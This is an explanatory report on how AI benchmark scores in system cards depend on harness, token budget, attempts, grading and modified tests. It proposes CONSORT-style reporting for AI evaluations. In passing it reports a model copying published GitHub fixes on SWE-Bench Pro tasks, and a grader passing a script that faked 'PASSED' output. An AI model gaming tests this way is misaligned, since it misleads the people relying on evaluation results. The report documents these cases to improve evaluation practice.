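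Small tests exaggerate the effect of method on scores. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness moved GPT-4o's score by 27 percentage points, but the test had only 15 tasks, so the difference was four tasks. Another model's score changed by two tasks when the same run was repeated. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether four models followed banking rules. One model ranked first with 93.6% when a second model reviewed its work, and last with 82.1% when it had to search for the rules. That drop is statistically significant, although the differences between models ranked next to each other are not.

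Access to a single tool can change a score more than the choice of harness does. SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from public software projects whose fixes are on GitHub. Dan and colleagues found that a leading model with internet access had copied the published fix on 351 of the tasks it solved. When GitHub was blocked, the model solved 237 of those tasks, 114 fewer, which is a drop of almost 16 points on the 731-task test. Liu and Han threw out their first runs for the same reason. The most important detail for a card to disclose about a score on this kind of test is whether the model had internet access.

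### Reasoning effort and token budget

Many models let the user choose how much they reason before answering, and this setting can change a score a lot. GPT-5 scored about 22 points higher on SWE-bench Verified with extended reasoning than without it. Developers sometimes test a setting other than the default. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives "medium" as that model's default, but according to Tenten, Google used "high" for its launch score on DeepSWE, another programming test.

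McFadyen and colleagues gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far larger token budgets than usual on five tests and recorded how the scores rose as the models used more tokens.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
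| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied widely between models, and FrontierMath had only 12 tasks. Programming scores do depend on budget, although the gains on the two programming tests were small. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised programming scores by about 25%, and the usual budgets for those tests are already large enough to capture most of that gain. On HealthBench, a medical test in which models cannot easily check their own work, extra tokens hardly helped at any budget.

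Token budgets matter most for claims that a model falls short of a danger threshold. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the best models' 80% time horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so progress over the past year looked about 60% faster at the larger budget. A developer that tests every model at the same small budget could therefore underestimate both its newest model's capabilities and the rate of progress.

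AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security company Irregular, found that about 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average. AISI cautions that the results cover only cybersecurity and that METR's work suggests the pattern may not hold for all programming tasks.

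A model may also stop well before it reaches a generous limit. On PostTrainBench, agents get 10 hours to train a small language model, but several stop after two to four, according to joelbkr in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*. Longer runs tend to score higher on this benchmark, so readers need to know both the limit and how much of it the model used.

### Attempts and the rule for choosing among them

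If a model has a chance p of solving an item on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves an item 40% of the time will succeed at least once in three attempts 78% of the time. A developer could honestly report either number, but the second reflects the success rate for a user who can recognise the right answer among three. Reporting the best of three attempts can also hide differences between harnesses. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on AI research tasks. The best of three attempts varied by at most 0.035 between harnesses, on a scale with a maximum of 1, while the average of three varied by up to 0.055.

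Letting a model submit more than one answer within an attempt has a similar effect. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions and counted an item as solved if any of them was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, this raised the score above that for the first submission by 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it did not. Even the smaller gain somewhat overstates the model's ability, because the model may have replaced a right answer with a wrong one and still received credit. Counting only the first or only the last submission lowered scores on most of the tests.

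### Graders, crashes and refusals

The rule for awarding credit can affect a score more than any other setting. According to a Hacker News summary of Anthropic's June card, Claude Mythos 5 met 92.0% of the grading criteria on average on the Legal Agent Benchmark, but it met every criterion on only 16.91% of tasks. The same work could produce both figures. For example, if each task had 21 criteria and the model met each one independently 92% of the time, it would meet all 21 on about 17% of tasks.

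Graders can also be wrong. The original SWE-Bench Pro software could not grade some correct solutions because the model had edited a file that the grader also needed to change. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost a total of 44 runs this way. The software also gave full marks to a script that made no fixes and instead replaced the Python program with one that printed "PASSED". Dan and colleagues now grade each solution in a fresh copy of the environment, where that trick fails. Epoch AI considers the choice of model potentially important in tests graded by an AI model, but gives no figure for its effect.

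Some runs never produce an answer to grade. Liu and Han excluded runs lost to infrastructure faults but counted runs that reached a time or token limit. In their harness comparison, Dan and colleagues repeated any run that failed after reaching the time limit or crashing. Because they never repeated a success, this rule can only raise a score. They applied it to every harness, so it was fair to the harnesses, but it makes the scores a poor match for anyone else's single runs.

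A score also depends on how the tester handles refusals. Suppose safeguards block 20 questions on a 200-question test, and the model answers 126 of the other 180 correctly. The score is 63% if the tester counts the refusals as failures and 70% if the tester excludes them. If a weaker model answers the blocked questions instead and gets 10 right, the score is 68%.

### DeepSWE scores in September 2026

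Four companies released models in the first days of September and reported these scores on DeepSWE:

| Model | Developer | DeepSWE score |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 75.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 74.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 67.4% |

The four scores in the table, which put Meta first and Anthropic well behind, did not come from one experiment, as Marie (2026) pointed out in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*. Google and Meta tested their own models and took their rivals' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard run by DataCurve. OpenAI repeated Anthropic's 67.4% for Fable 5.1 in its table. Anthropic states in its card that it generally takes other developers' figures from their own reports or from public leaderboards. Reusing a published score is fine if the setup was the same, but Marie objects that a new model may get the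 newest harness and the highest effort setting while its rivals appear with older results.

Other scores from the same week show how much the setups could differ. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7% for the same two models. The difference must come from the version of the test, the setup or the scoring. Switching from full to partial credit could raise scores that much, but so could several other changes.

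Some of these details are public for DeepSWE. Anthropic and Google both used version 1.1 of the test, and Google ran Gemini in a mini-SWE harness at high effort. To compare the four scores, a reader would also need the harness, effort setting, time and token limits, and number of attempts for each of the others. The number of test items matters too, because the top three scores are within 1.7 points of each other and could easily be tied. The most useful missing fact is whether DataCurve's leaderboard used the same settings as the developers. If so, its scores would be directly comparable with theirs. Otherwise, a fair comparison could shrink or widen Fable 5.1's deficit of 6 to 8 points, which is no larger than some of the harness effects that Liu and Han measured.

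### Modified benchmarks

Developers also change the tests themselves. For its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA, a test about fixing faulty laboratory procedures, so that the model had to write a short answer. This made the test harder and more realistic, since a scientist with a failed experiment doesn't get a list of possible causes, but it also meant that scores on the two versions couldn't be compared. With four options per question, a model that knew half the answers and guessed the rest would average 62.5% on the original and 50% on the rewritten version. The rewritten version also needs someone to judge the written answers, and human scores on the original no longer provide a baseline.

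Repairing a test can change the results even more. Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and repaired or removed 480, many of which had hidden requirements. One task required the program to drop ".app" from an application's name, but the instructions didn't say so, and no model passed until the team added that requirement to them. Google Cloud lists a score of 61.6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash on SWE-Bench Pro, while Dan and colleagues report 94.9% on the repaired version. Differences in setup may account for some of that gap. Someone who saw both scores labeled "SWE-Bench Pro" would probably conclude that the model had improved greatly.

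Humanity's Last Exam now has several versions too. McFadyen and colleagues removed its multiple-choice questions and used up to 100 of the rest, and they warn against comparing their scores with published ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored lower than Gemini 3.7 Flash on the version in Google Cloud's guide (45.4% against 45.7%) but higher on a "verified" set of 1,811 questions (54.9% against 53.6%). Both differences are small enough to be chance, but someone could claim or deny progress by choosing which version to cite.

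Even a benchmark's version number may not fully identify the test. According to Tenten, Google's launch materials report that Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 89.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and its predecessor scored 85.8%, using the benchmark's default harness. Google Cloud's guide lists 90.8% and 81.6% for the same models and benchmark version but doesn't describe the method. The reported improvement is 3.6 points in the launch materials and 9.2 points in the guide.

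### What a re-run needs and what a reader needs

To re-run a test, an outsider needs every detail that affects what the model receives or how its output becomes a score. These include the exact prompts, the list of items, the grader, the rule for failed runs, and version numbers for all the software. Naming "Claude Code" without a version isn't enough, since popular harnesses get more than two updates a day, according to Liu and Han.

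Other details, such as how many setups the developer tried before choosing the one it reported, are unnecessary for a re-run but change what the result means. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which ten runs of one unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. A developer that tried ten equally good setups and reported the best could therefore gain a few points from luck alone.

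Another detail to report is how many runs reached a limit. In the tests by Dan and colleagues, 78 of Gemini's runs hit the 50-minute limit, and 65 of those passed anyway. At most 13 of the 642 tasks failed for lack of time, so a longer limit could have added no more than about 2 percentage points. A reader can repeat the test without these counts, but can't tell whether a low score is due to the model's ability or the time limit.

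### When the tested model is unavailable

Even with complete instructions, outsiders cannot reproduce a score if they cannot run the model, and sometimes the developer never released it. When Epoch AI tested the mathematical abilities of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, it could use only the public version, a "variation" of the model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* adds that there was no API, so the testers had to use the Gemini app. Their results apply to the public model and can neither confirm nor refute the Olympiad score.

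A developer may also rely on tests of a different model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) states that the model is unlikely to reach any of the company's danger thresholds because Gemini 3.7 Flash did not reach them and the new model is not meaningfully more capable in those areas. To check that claim, an outsider would need the 3.7 results and evidence that the two models are similar. Re-running the tests on 3.8 Flash would check the conclusion better than it would check the published results, which came from 3.7 Flash.

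Developers eventually withdraw most models, and a successor is a poor substitute for checking the old model's scores. Liu and Han tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash and its replacement, V4.1-Flash, on 45 hard tasks. In the Claude Code harness, the old model solved 21 and 23 tasks in two runs, and the new one solved 24 and 23. In the OpenCode harness, the old model solved 19 and the new one solved 27. Someone using the new model to check the old one's scores would have found good agreement in Claude Code and a large discrepancy in OpenCode.

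Anyone with suitable hardware can keep a copy of a model with downloadable weights and re-run the test later. For other models, outsiders can re-run the test only while the developer keeps the tested version available. After that, they can still recompute the score from item-level results, and if the developer also saved the model's answers, they can grade those again. Dan and colleagues' repaired grader changed some failures to passes without re-running the model, so saved answers can reveal a grading error even when the model is no longer available.

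## What did CONSORT change in clinical trials, and what carries over to AI evaluations?

Medical researchers faced the problem of incomplete trial reports long before anyone published a system card. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison group, so that any difference between the groups should come from the treatment or from luck. But many reports left out how researchers assigned patients, how many patients dropped out, or which result the trial was meant to measure. Trials with poor methods tend to exaggerate the benefits of treatments, and readers can't tell from an incomplete report whether a trial's methods were poor.

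CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a list of what every report of a randomised trial should contain. A group of trial researchers, statisticians and journal editors published it in 1996 and revised it in 2001 and 2010. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the current version, opens with a line from the late statistician Douglas Altman: "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done." To update the list, the team surveyed 317 people about possible changes and then discussed the results with 30 experts.

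### The 2025 checklist

CONSORT 2025 has 30 items and a diagram that shows how many participants remained at each stage of the trial. Under its new section on open science, researchers should name the public registry where they recorded the trial and give its identifying number and the registration date. They should also say where to find the protocol (the full plan of the trial) and the statistical analysis plan. Under a new item, they should state where and how others can get the anonymised data for each participant, a guide to what each variable means, and the analysis code.

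Researchers often have good reasons to change a trial after it starts, and CONSORT allows this as long as they report and explain important changes. For each main result, they should give the number of participants analysed, the size of the effect and its precision, such as a 95% confidence interval. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* that researchers often mistakenly give a separate interval for each group instead of one for the difference between them. A system card has the same problem when it shows two models' scores with separate error bars but no interval for the difference.

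CONSORT covers only how researchers report a trial, not how they design or run it, so a researcher can report a bad trial completely. Hopewell and colleagues warn against using CONSORT to grade a trial's quality.

### Evidence that reporting improved

The main evidence comes from a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical research. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises the review's 50 evaluations, which covered 16,604 trials. On 25 of 27 measures, reporting was more complete in journals that endorsed CONSORT than in those that did not. Five of the differences were statistically significant at the 1% level. Reports in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to describe how the researchers had hidden upcoming assignments from the people enrolling patients, and about 60% more likely to explain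 how they had chosen the sample size. Reports in both groups described the treatments equally well.

None of the 50 evaluations was a randomised experiment, so CONSORT may not have caused the difference. Journals that endorse a reporting standard may already have had more careful editors. A journal also counted as endorsing CONSORT if it only recommended the checklist to authors, and the review could not assess whether editors enforced the checklist. Three of the summary's five authors had led the development of CONSORT, and a fourth worked for CONSORT. Still, Hopewell and colleagues, who include two of those leaders, concede that nobody can prove a causal effect.

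Later studies found that reporting improved gradually. *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* used an AI model to check 21,041 trial reports. The average share of CONSORT items reported rose from 27.3% for 1966–1990 to 33.9% for the 1990s and 57.0% for 2010–2024. Most of the increase came after CONSORT appeared, but research practice changed in many other ways over those decades. *The effect of the CONSORT statement* found only a slight decrease over time in how often Cochrane reviewers had to rate a trial's risk of bias as "unclear".

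The CONSORT checklist probably improved trial reporting, but in the latest period the average report still left out more than 40% of the items. A voluntary checklist for system cards might bring a similar improvement, but probably not a larger one.

### Switched outcomes

An outcome is something a trial measures, such as deaths within a year or pain after six weeks. Researchers who measure many outcomes can report the ones that favour the treatment and leave out the rest. Registration makes such omissions easier to detect, because researchers have to name their outcomes publicly before they have results. In September 2004, an influential group of medical journal editors announced that they would consider publishing only trials registered before the first patient enrolled. Registrations rose substantially, although a survey ten years later found that only 78 of 168 high-impact journals required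 registration for all recent trials.

Registering a plan doesn't guarantee that researchers will follow it. Hopewell and colleagues cite a comparison of 102 trials with their protocols, in which 62% of the reports had added, dropped or changed at least one primary outcome, the result that matters most. In a similar study of 48 Canadian trials, the figure was 40%. None of the reports in either study mentioned the changes.

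In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested whether leading journals would correct trial reports that misreported outcomes. They checked all 67 trials published over six weeks in late 2015 by five journals that CONSORT listed as endorsers. For each trial, they compared the published outcomes with the protocol or registry entry from before the trial began, and counted a change as correct if the report declared it. The reports presented 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones correctly. They also added an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes per trial. Discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials broke CONSORT's rules.

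The COMPare team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. Both said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, although their articles included outcomes that had not been planned. The *New England Journal* also said that it had never required authors to follow CONSORT, and that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, a task that took the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial.

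Some of these discrepancies may have been minor. Goldacre and colleagues counted every undeclared change without judging whether it affected a trial's conclusions. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* reviewed the documents behind some of the disputed articles and found nothing to justify a correction. But an earlier review that the team cites suggests that some switching does mislead readers. It found primary outcome discrepancies in a median of 31% of trials. In the studies that checked the effect on statistical significance, switching favoured significant results in half the trials.

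Registration created the dated public record that COMPare needed to check trial reports, but it did not stop researchers from switching outcomes, even in journals whose editors could have insisted on it. The record was often poor. Only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol from before the trial started, and one trial had three conflicting sets of planned outcomes. An equivalent for system cards would work better if each developer kept a single plan in one place.

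### Promised data

In July 2018, the same group of editors began requiring a data-sharing statement with every trial report. Researchers must state whether they will share data, but the policy does not require them to share it. *Evaluation of Data Sharing* (Danchev, Min and colleagues, 2021) examined 487 trials published in three leading journals after the policy took effect. In 334 of the reports, researchers said they would share data, but the study found only two public data sets, both from the same trial. Another 89 reports named a repository where the data would be available on application, but only 17 of those data sets were there. About half of the missing ones were due to be released only after a waiting period or a product's approval, so some may have appeared later.

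Promises to share data on request were even less reliable in a study of surgical trials. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* describes an attempt to obtain data from 130 trials, 65 from before the editors' policy and 65 from after it. Five reports offered data by email, but the researchers could not reach any of the five teams. They obtained data from two trials in each group.

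Researchers publish plans much more often than data. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 82% of 600 highly cited trials had a full protocol available and 74% had an analysis plan. Data were already available for 16 of the 600, and both data and code for three. Protocols are less accessible for the average trial than for these prominent ones. In the sample of 21,041 reports, only 2.2% told readers how to get the protocol.

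Hopewell and colleagues describe a reanalysis of patient-level data from six trials of the drug gabapentin, which found important harms that the published reports had not disclosed. They also note concerns about fraudulent trials that become apparent only when someone inspects the raw data. AI developers should likewise publish item-level results with the system card, because outsiders should assume that results offered later or on request may never arrive.

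### From trial reports to system cards

CONSORT can be applied to a system card by treating the model as the treatment and the test items as the patients. The table gives the closest equivalents, with item numbers from the *CONSORT 2025 checklist* (2025).

| CONSORT item | In a trial report | In a system card |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Registration | Registry, number and date | Dated public record of the planned tests, main measures and danger thresholds, made before testing |
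| 3. Protocol and analysis plan | Where to find both | Harness, prompts, tools and settings; rules for scoring, repeats and failed runs |
| 4. Data sharing | Data for each participant, guide to the variables, code | Item-level results, guide to the columns, scoring code |
| 10. Changes after the start | What changed and why | Any change to the items, grader, settings or main measure, with the date and reason |
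| 12a. Eligibility | Who could take part | How the developer chose items and decided which to remove |
| 14. Outcomes | Exact measure and time point | Exact measure, such as full or partial credit, and one attempt or the best of several |
| 16. Sample size and stopping | Why this many patients; rules for stopping early | Why this many items and attempts; rules for stopping early |
| 20a. Blinding | Who knew which treatment a patient received | Whether graders knew which model wrote an answer |
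| 21b–c. Analysis group and missing data | Who counts, and how the analysis treats missing results | Which runs count, and how the score treats timeouts, crashes and refusals |
| 22. Participant flow | Participants at each stage, with reasons for losses | Items and runs at each stage, with reasons for losses |
| 24a. Treatment as delivered | What patients actually received | Which model version actually answered, with which safeguards, and how many tokens it used |
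| 26. Numbers and effect sizes | Numbers analysed, effect and precision | Number of items, score, gap to the comparison model, and an interval for each |

Registration would change current practice the most. Suppose a new model is no better than its predecessor, and the developer compares the two on 20 independent tests. On each test, there is a 2.5% chance that the new model will appear significantly better by luck. The chance that this happens on at least one test is

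1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%

If the developer publishes only that test, readers will probably conclude that the new model is better. Readers who know that the developer planned 20 tests can ask about the other 19.

A developer may decide whether a result crosses a danger threshold only after seeing the result. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold allows this, because outsiders don't know what result would cross it. A registered threshold would name the test, the settings and the score that would change the decision. Anthropic's 85% mark on CoBench for replacing its research staff comes close to this. A score below that is evidence for the company's claim that a model falls short, and Anthropic can't easily change the mark later without anyone noticing.

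The item on treatment as delivered matters because plans and practice often differ. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 102 trials of weight-loss surgery in which only 14% of the reports described how the surgeons actually performed the operation. In an AI evaluation, a tester can plan to test one model and end up partly testing another, as happened with Claude Fable 5 and its fallback model.

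Some parts of the CONSORT checklist have no useful equivalent in AI evaluations. Several items cover how researchers randomised the patients, because a patient usually gets only one of the treatments and the groups have to be comparable. Two models can both attempt every task in an evaluation, so nobody needs to divide the tasks between them.

CONSORT applies directly to AI studies that are randomised trials. For example, a developer might give a model to a randomly chosen group of people and compare their work with that of a group without it. The CONSORT-AI extension covers only trials of AI in medicine.

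### A flow diagram for a test

The template in *CONSORT 2025 Flow Diagram* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) follows participants through enrolment, allocation to a treatment, follow-up and analysis. At each stage, researchers report how many people remained, how many they lost and why. A review cited by Hopewell and colleagues found that reports with such a diagram described what happened to participants much more thoroughly than reports without one.

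Here is the same idea for a hypothetical test of 500 items, with one attempt at each:

| Stage in a trial | Stage in the test | Items | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed for eligibility | Items in the full test | 500 | Developer removed 18 as faulty |
| Allocated to treatment | Items run | 482 | Model received all 482 |
| Completed follow-up | Runs that finished | 475 | 7 timed out |
| Analysed | Items scored | 482 | 392 solved, 83 wrong, 7 timed out and counted as failures |

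The model solved 392 items, but the developer could report any of three scores:

- 392 / 500 = 78.4%, counting every item in the test
- 392 / 482 = 81.3%, counting every item the developer ran
- 392 / 475 = 82.5%, counting only the runs that finished

The highest and lowest scores differ by 4.1 points, more than twice the standard error of 1.8 points. A larger test would reduce the standard error but not this gap, if the same shares of items were faulty or timed out.

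A principle from clinical trials helps to choose among the three. Rules about who may enter a trial don't bias the comparison between the groups, because researchers apply them before assigning anyone to a treatment. Excluding patients afterwards can bias it, because patients often drop out for reasons connected with the treatment, such as side effects. Researchers therefore usually recommend analysing all patients in the groups they were randomly assigned to, which is called an intention-to-treat analysis.

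By the same reasoning, 81.3% should be the main score here. The developer removed the 18 faulty items before running the model, and can remove them for every other model. The seven timeouts happened during the test and may reflect a weakness of the model, so they should count as failures. Suppose a rival model finished all 482 items and solved 395, for a score of 82.0%. If the first developer left out its timeouts and reported 82.5%, its model would appear ahead despite having solved three fewer items.

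Just as importantly, the diagram should state when the developer removed the faulty items and whether it had already seen the results, because the final counts don't show this. Suppose the developer had run all 500 items first, looked for faults only among the 108 that its model failed, and found the same 18. Removing them would raise the score from 78.4% to 81.3%, as before. But the developer would have kept any faulty items its model got right, and a rival would lose credit for any of the 18 it had solved.

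Readers can also use the diagram to calculate how much the losses could have affected the score. If the model had solved all seven timed-out items with more time, it would have scored 399/482, or 82.8%, so the time limits lowered its score by at most 1.5 points. A similar diagram for GPT-5's SWE-bench Verified score would have shown the 23 omitted items beside the score instead of in a note.

For a real test, the diagram should count both items and runs, since five attempts at each of the 482 items would make 2,410 runs. It should also show how many runs the developer repeated after a crash and how many answers came from a fallback model. To compare two models, a developer can put their counts in adjacent columns, as a trial diagram does for its two groups.

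### How far the analogy holds

Trial researchers depend on organisations that can insist on better reporting. Journals can refuse an unregistered trial, funders can require researchers to share data, and regulators can keep a drug off the market. Laws in the United States, Britain and Europe also call for results to be posted in a public registry within a year of a trial's end. System cards have far fewer gatekeepers. An AI developer publishes its card on its own website, where no editor can reject it, though standards such as STREAM and some newer laws add a little pressure.

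Medical journal editors were better at imposing a simple rule that anyone could verify than at checking individual reports. COMPare showed that checking was poor at five of the most prestigious journals in medicine. People had been calling for trial registration for decades, but registrations rose sharply only after editors made it a condition of publication. For system cards, the lack of editorial review may therefore matter much less than the lack of anyone who can make registration a condition of release. A developer could still register its tests voluntarily, and outsiders could then compare the plan with the card without anyone's permission.

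Outside pressure is also more necessary when the organisation reporting a result profits from it. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 75 methodological studies, in which industry-funded research reached favourable conclusions 34% more often than other research. Trials in which the funder probably had a strong influence on the design, analysis or reporting exaggerated treatment effects by an average of 12%. The bias may well differ in size in AI, but a developer that designs, runs and reports tests of its own product has at least as much influence as those funders.

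Clinical trials and AI evaluations differ most in what it costs to repeat a test. The median late-stage drug company trial cost $21.4 million in 2010–2015. AISI paid an average of about $10 per run for its cybersecurity tasks, and at that rate, running a model once on all 482 items above would cost less than $5,000. An outsider with access to the model and the test can therefore check a score directly, which readers of a trial report can almost never do. The parts of a card that make a re-run possible deserve more weight than their equivalents in CONSORT, and if a developer provides them, readers have to take less of the rest of the card on trust.

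AI evaluations are faster and cheaper to run than clinical trials, which makes selective reporting easier. An AI developer can run the same test ten times in a few days, publish the best result and gain a few points by luck, whereas a drug company can't secretly do this with a large trial. An outsider who re-ran the test would probably get a lower score than the published one, but a single lower score could also be bad luck. Knowing how many runs the developer planned and how many it carried out would help outsiders tell which explanation is right, but they can check the planned number only if the developer published its plan beforehand.

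Registration is harder to define for models, however. A trial has a clear starting point, when the first patient enrols, but developers test unfinished versions of a model throughout training. Registering every test would be impractical and would reveal unreleased work. A more realistic rule would cover only the final round of tests on the version the developer intends to release. The developer would write a dated plan for those tests and publish it with the card if it couldn't do so earlier. Outsiders would then need proof that the date is genuine.

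Sharing data should be easier for AI developers than for trial researchers, who have to protect patients' privacy and may share only what patients agreed to. A list of the programming tasks a model solved includes no patient data. Even in medicine, researchers seldom cited privacy when they declined to share data. Danchev and colleagues found 153 reports in which researchers declined, of which 15 cited privacy and 83 gave no reason.

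## What do system cards disclose today, and what do standards and laws ask of them?

The largest audit of published AI evaluation results suggests that developers seldom report their results in detail. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, published by 30 organisations that included developers, leaderboards and independent testers. They then checked what information accompanied each score.

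### The Evaluation Cards audit

The audit sorted the results into 50,461 entries, each for one model, one benchmark and one way of scoring it. Of these, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one setting that the team considers essential for re-running a test. An ordinary test has only two such settings, the temperature and the maximum number of tokens. For tests of agents, the team also looked for the harness, the evaluation plan and the evaluation limits. The token limit was missing from 95.6% of entries and the temperature from 93.9%. No entry for an agent test gave the evaluation plan or the evaluation limits.

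These settings are a crude measure of whether someone could re-run a test. An entry could pass without giving the random seed or the hardware. It could also fail for omitting a setting that hardly matters. Epoch AI found that changing the prompt and temperature on a science test moved scores about as much as repeating the test unchanged.

The team also counts a setting as absent if its database lacks it, even if the developer published it. The database gets its results from automatic converters, copies of leaderboards and volunteers. Someone who copies a score from a system card may omit the footnote that gives the token limit. Reuel and colleagues argue that the gaps are in the public record and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. That is probably right for leaderboards, but someone who reads a system card closely may find settings that are missing from the database.

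This matters most for the audit's harshest finding, which covers 180 combinations of model and benchmark that had results from both the developer and an outside tester. The outside testers' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records contained 0.0%. But developers do sometimes publish these settings. Anthropic's September card, for example, gives a limit of 1 million tokens for Humanity's Last Exam. The 0.0% therefore probably reflects how people collected the developers' scores as well as what the developers left out. It is still plausible that outside testers' records are more complete, because many outside testers use standard software that saves the settings automatically.

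Documentation of the benchmarks themselves looks just as thin. The team checked 28 fields for each benchmark, such as its purpose, scoring and known limitations, and the median benchmark had three of them (10.7%). But much of this information comes from a separate collection of benchmark descriptions that covered only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark may well have no description there. One of the fields that nobody had filled in, on whether a benchmark is still maintained, first appeared in the audit's own format.

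For 98.2% of the 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, though that party was often a leaderboard or an independent tester rather than the developer. Reporting by the developer alone was most common for agent benchmarks (15.1%) and general ones (12.5%), and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%). A score from a second party would be especially useful for agent benchmarks, because differences in tools and limits can change those scores most.

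The audit found that scores differed by more than 5% in 7.2% of the roughly 900 combinations that more than one party had reported. Among the 181 groups in which different organisations had reported the same metric, the share was 51.9% (94 groups). The second rate is more relevant to reproducibility, because two scores on different metrics can't confirm or contradict each other. But the 181 groups are a tiny and probably unrepresentative part of the record, since people are more likely to test popular models or to repeat a test whose result they doubt.

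The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance. If two testers each ran the earlier model, which has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 items, once with identical settings, their scores would differ by more than 5 points about 44% of the time. Such a gap would never occur with a model that always solved the same items. Without the number of items and runs, nobody can tell how many of the 94 disagreements came from differences in method.

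The audit suggests that public databases usually don't store enough information with a score for someone to re-run the test. Finding out what a developer disclosed requires reading the system card.

### Anthropic's September card

The capability section of Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is about 40 pages long. It opens with a table of results on 13 benchmarks and states the default method for all of them: maximum reasoning effort, default sampling settings, and an average over five runs. The rest of the section describes each test and notes exceptions. The amount of detail varies a lot from test to test:

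| Test | Where the score appears | Items | Runs per item | Uncertainty | Harness or tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Table and text | 66 | 10 or 15 | Standard error | Claude Code, with options |
| Toolathlon Verified | Text and its own table | 108 | 3 | None, but three pass rates | Internal copy of the official harness |
| Legal Agent Benchmark | Text | 1,235 | 5 | ± 0.92, type not stated | Internal harness with fewer tools |
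| SWE-bench Pro | Table and text | Not stated | 5 | None | Not stated |
| Organic chemistry | Text and chart | Not stated | 5 by default | None | Code execution and file editor |
| CritPT-Corrected | Chart | 71 | 16 | None stated | "With tools" |
| DRACO | Chart | 100 | 5 by default | None stated | Search, web access and code execution |

The best entries give a lot of detail. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, Anthropic gives the number of tasks and runs, the effort setting, the harness and the standard error. It also compares its results with the public leaderboard. Claude Opus 5 scored 52.3% in Anthropic's test and 51.8% on the leaderboard, and Claude Fable 5 scored 42.0% and 44.5%.

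This much detail even allows an outsider to question the standard error, which Anthropic puts at between 1.6 and 2 points for each model. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% over 660 runs. If those runs were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.609 × 0.391 / 660) ≈ 1.9 points

The same formula gives 1.6 points for the other three models, which had 990 runs each. These values match the published range, which suggests that Anthropic counted every run as a separate item. When a model attempts the same tasks repeatedly, this mistake makes the standard error too small. Standard errors this small would be accurate for performance on new tasks of the same kind only if all 66 tasks were about equally hard.

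On the next test in the card, Terminal-Bench-Science, Anthropic reports a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points from a similar number of runs. It explains that each model solves about two-thirds of the 70 tasks either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time, so most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. If success rates vary as much across the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, its true standard error is about 4 points. Fable 5.1's 3.5-point lead over Opus 5 would be much less certain than it looks, although a task-by-task comparison might still confirm it. With each model's success rate on each of the 66 tasks, readers could calculate the standard error and make that comparison themselves.

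Anthropic reports three success rates for Fable 5.1 on Toolathlon, a test of using office software and other applications, and readers can use them to work out how many tasks the model solved three times, twice, once or never. Anthropic ran each of the 108 tasks three times. The model solved 73.1% of the tasks (79) every time and 81.5% (88) at least once, so it solved nine tasks once or twice. Overall, it succeeded in 77.8% of the 324 runs, or 252. The 79 tasks it always solved account for 237 of these successes, which leaves 15 for the other nine, so it must have solved six of them twice and three once.

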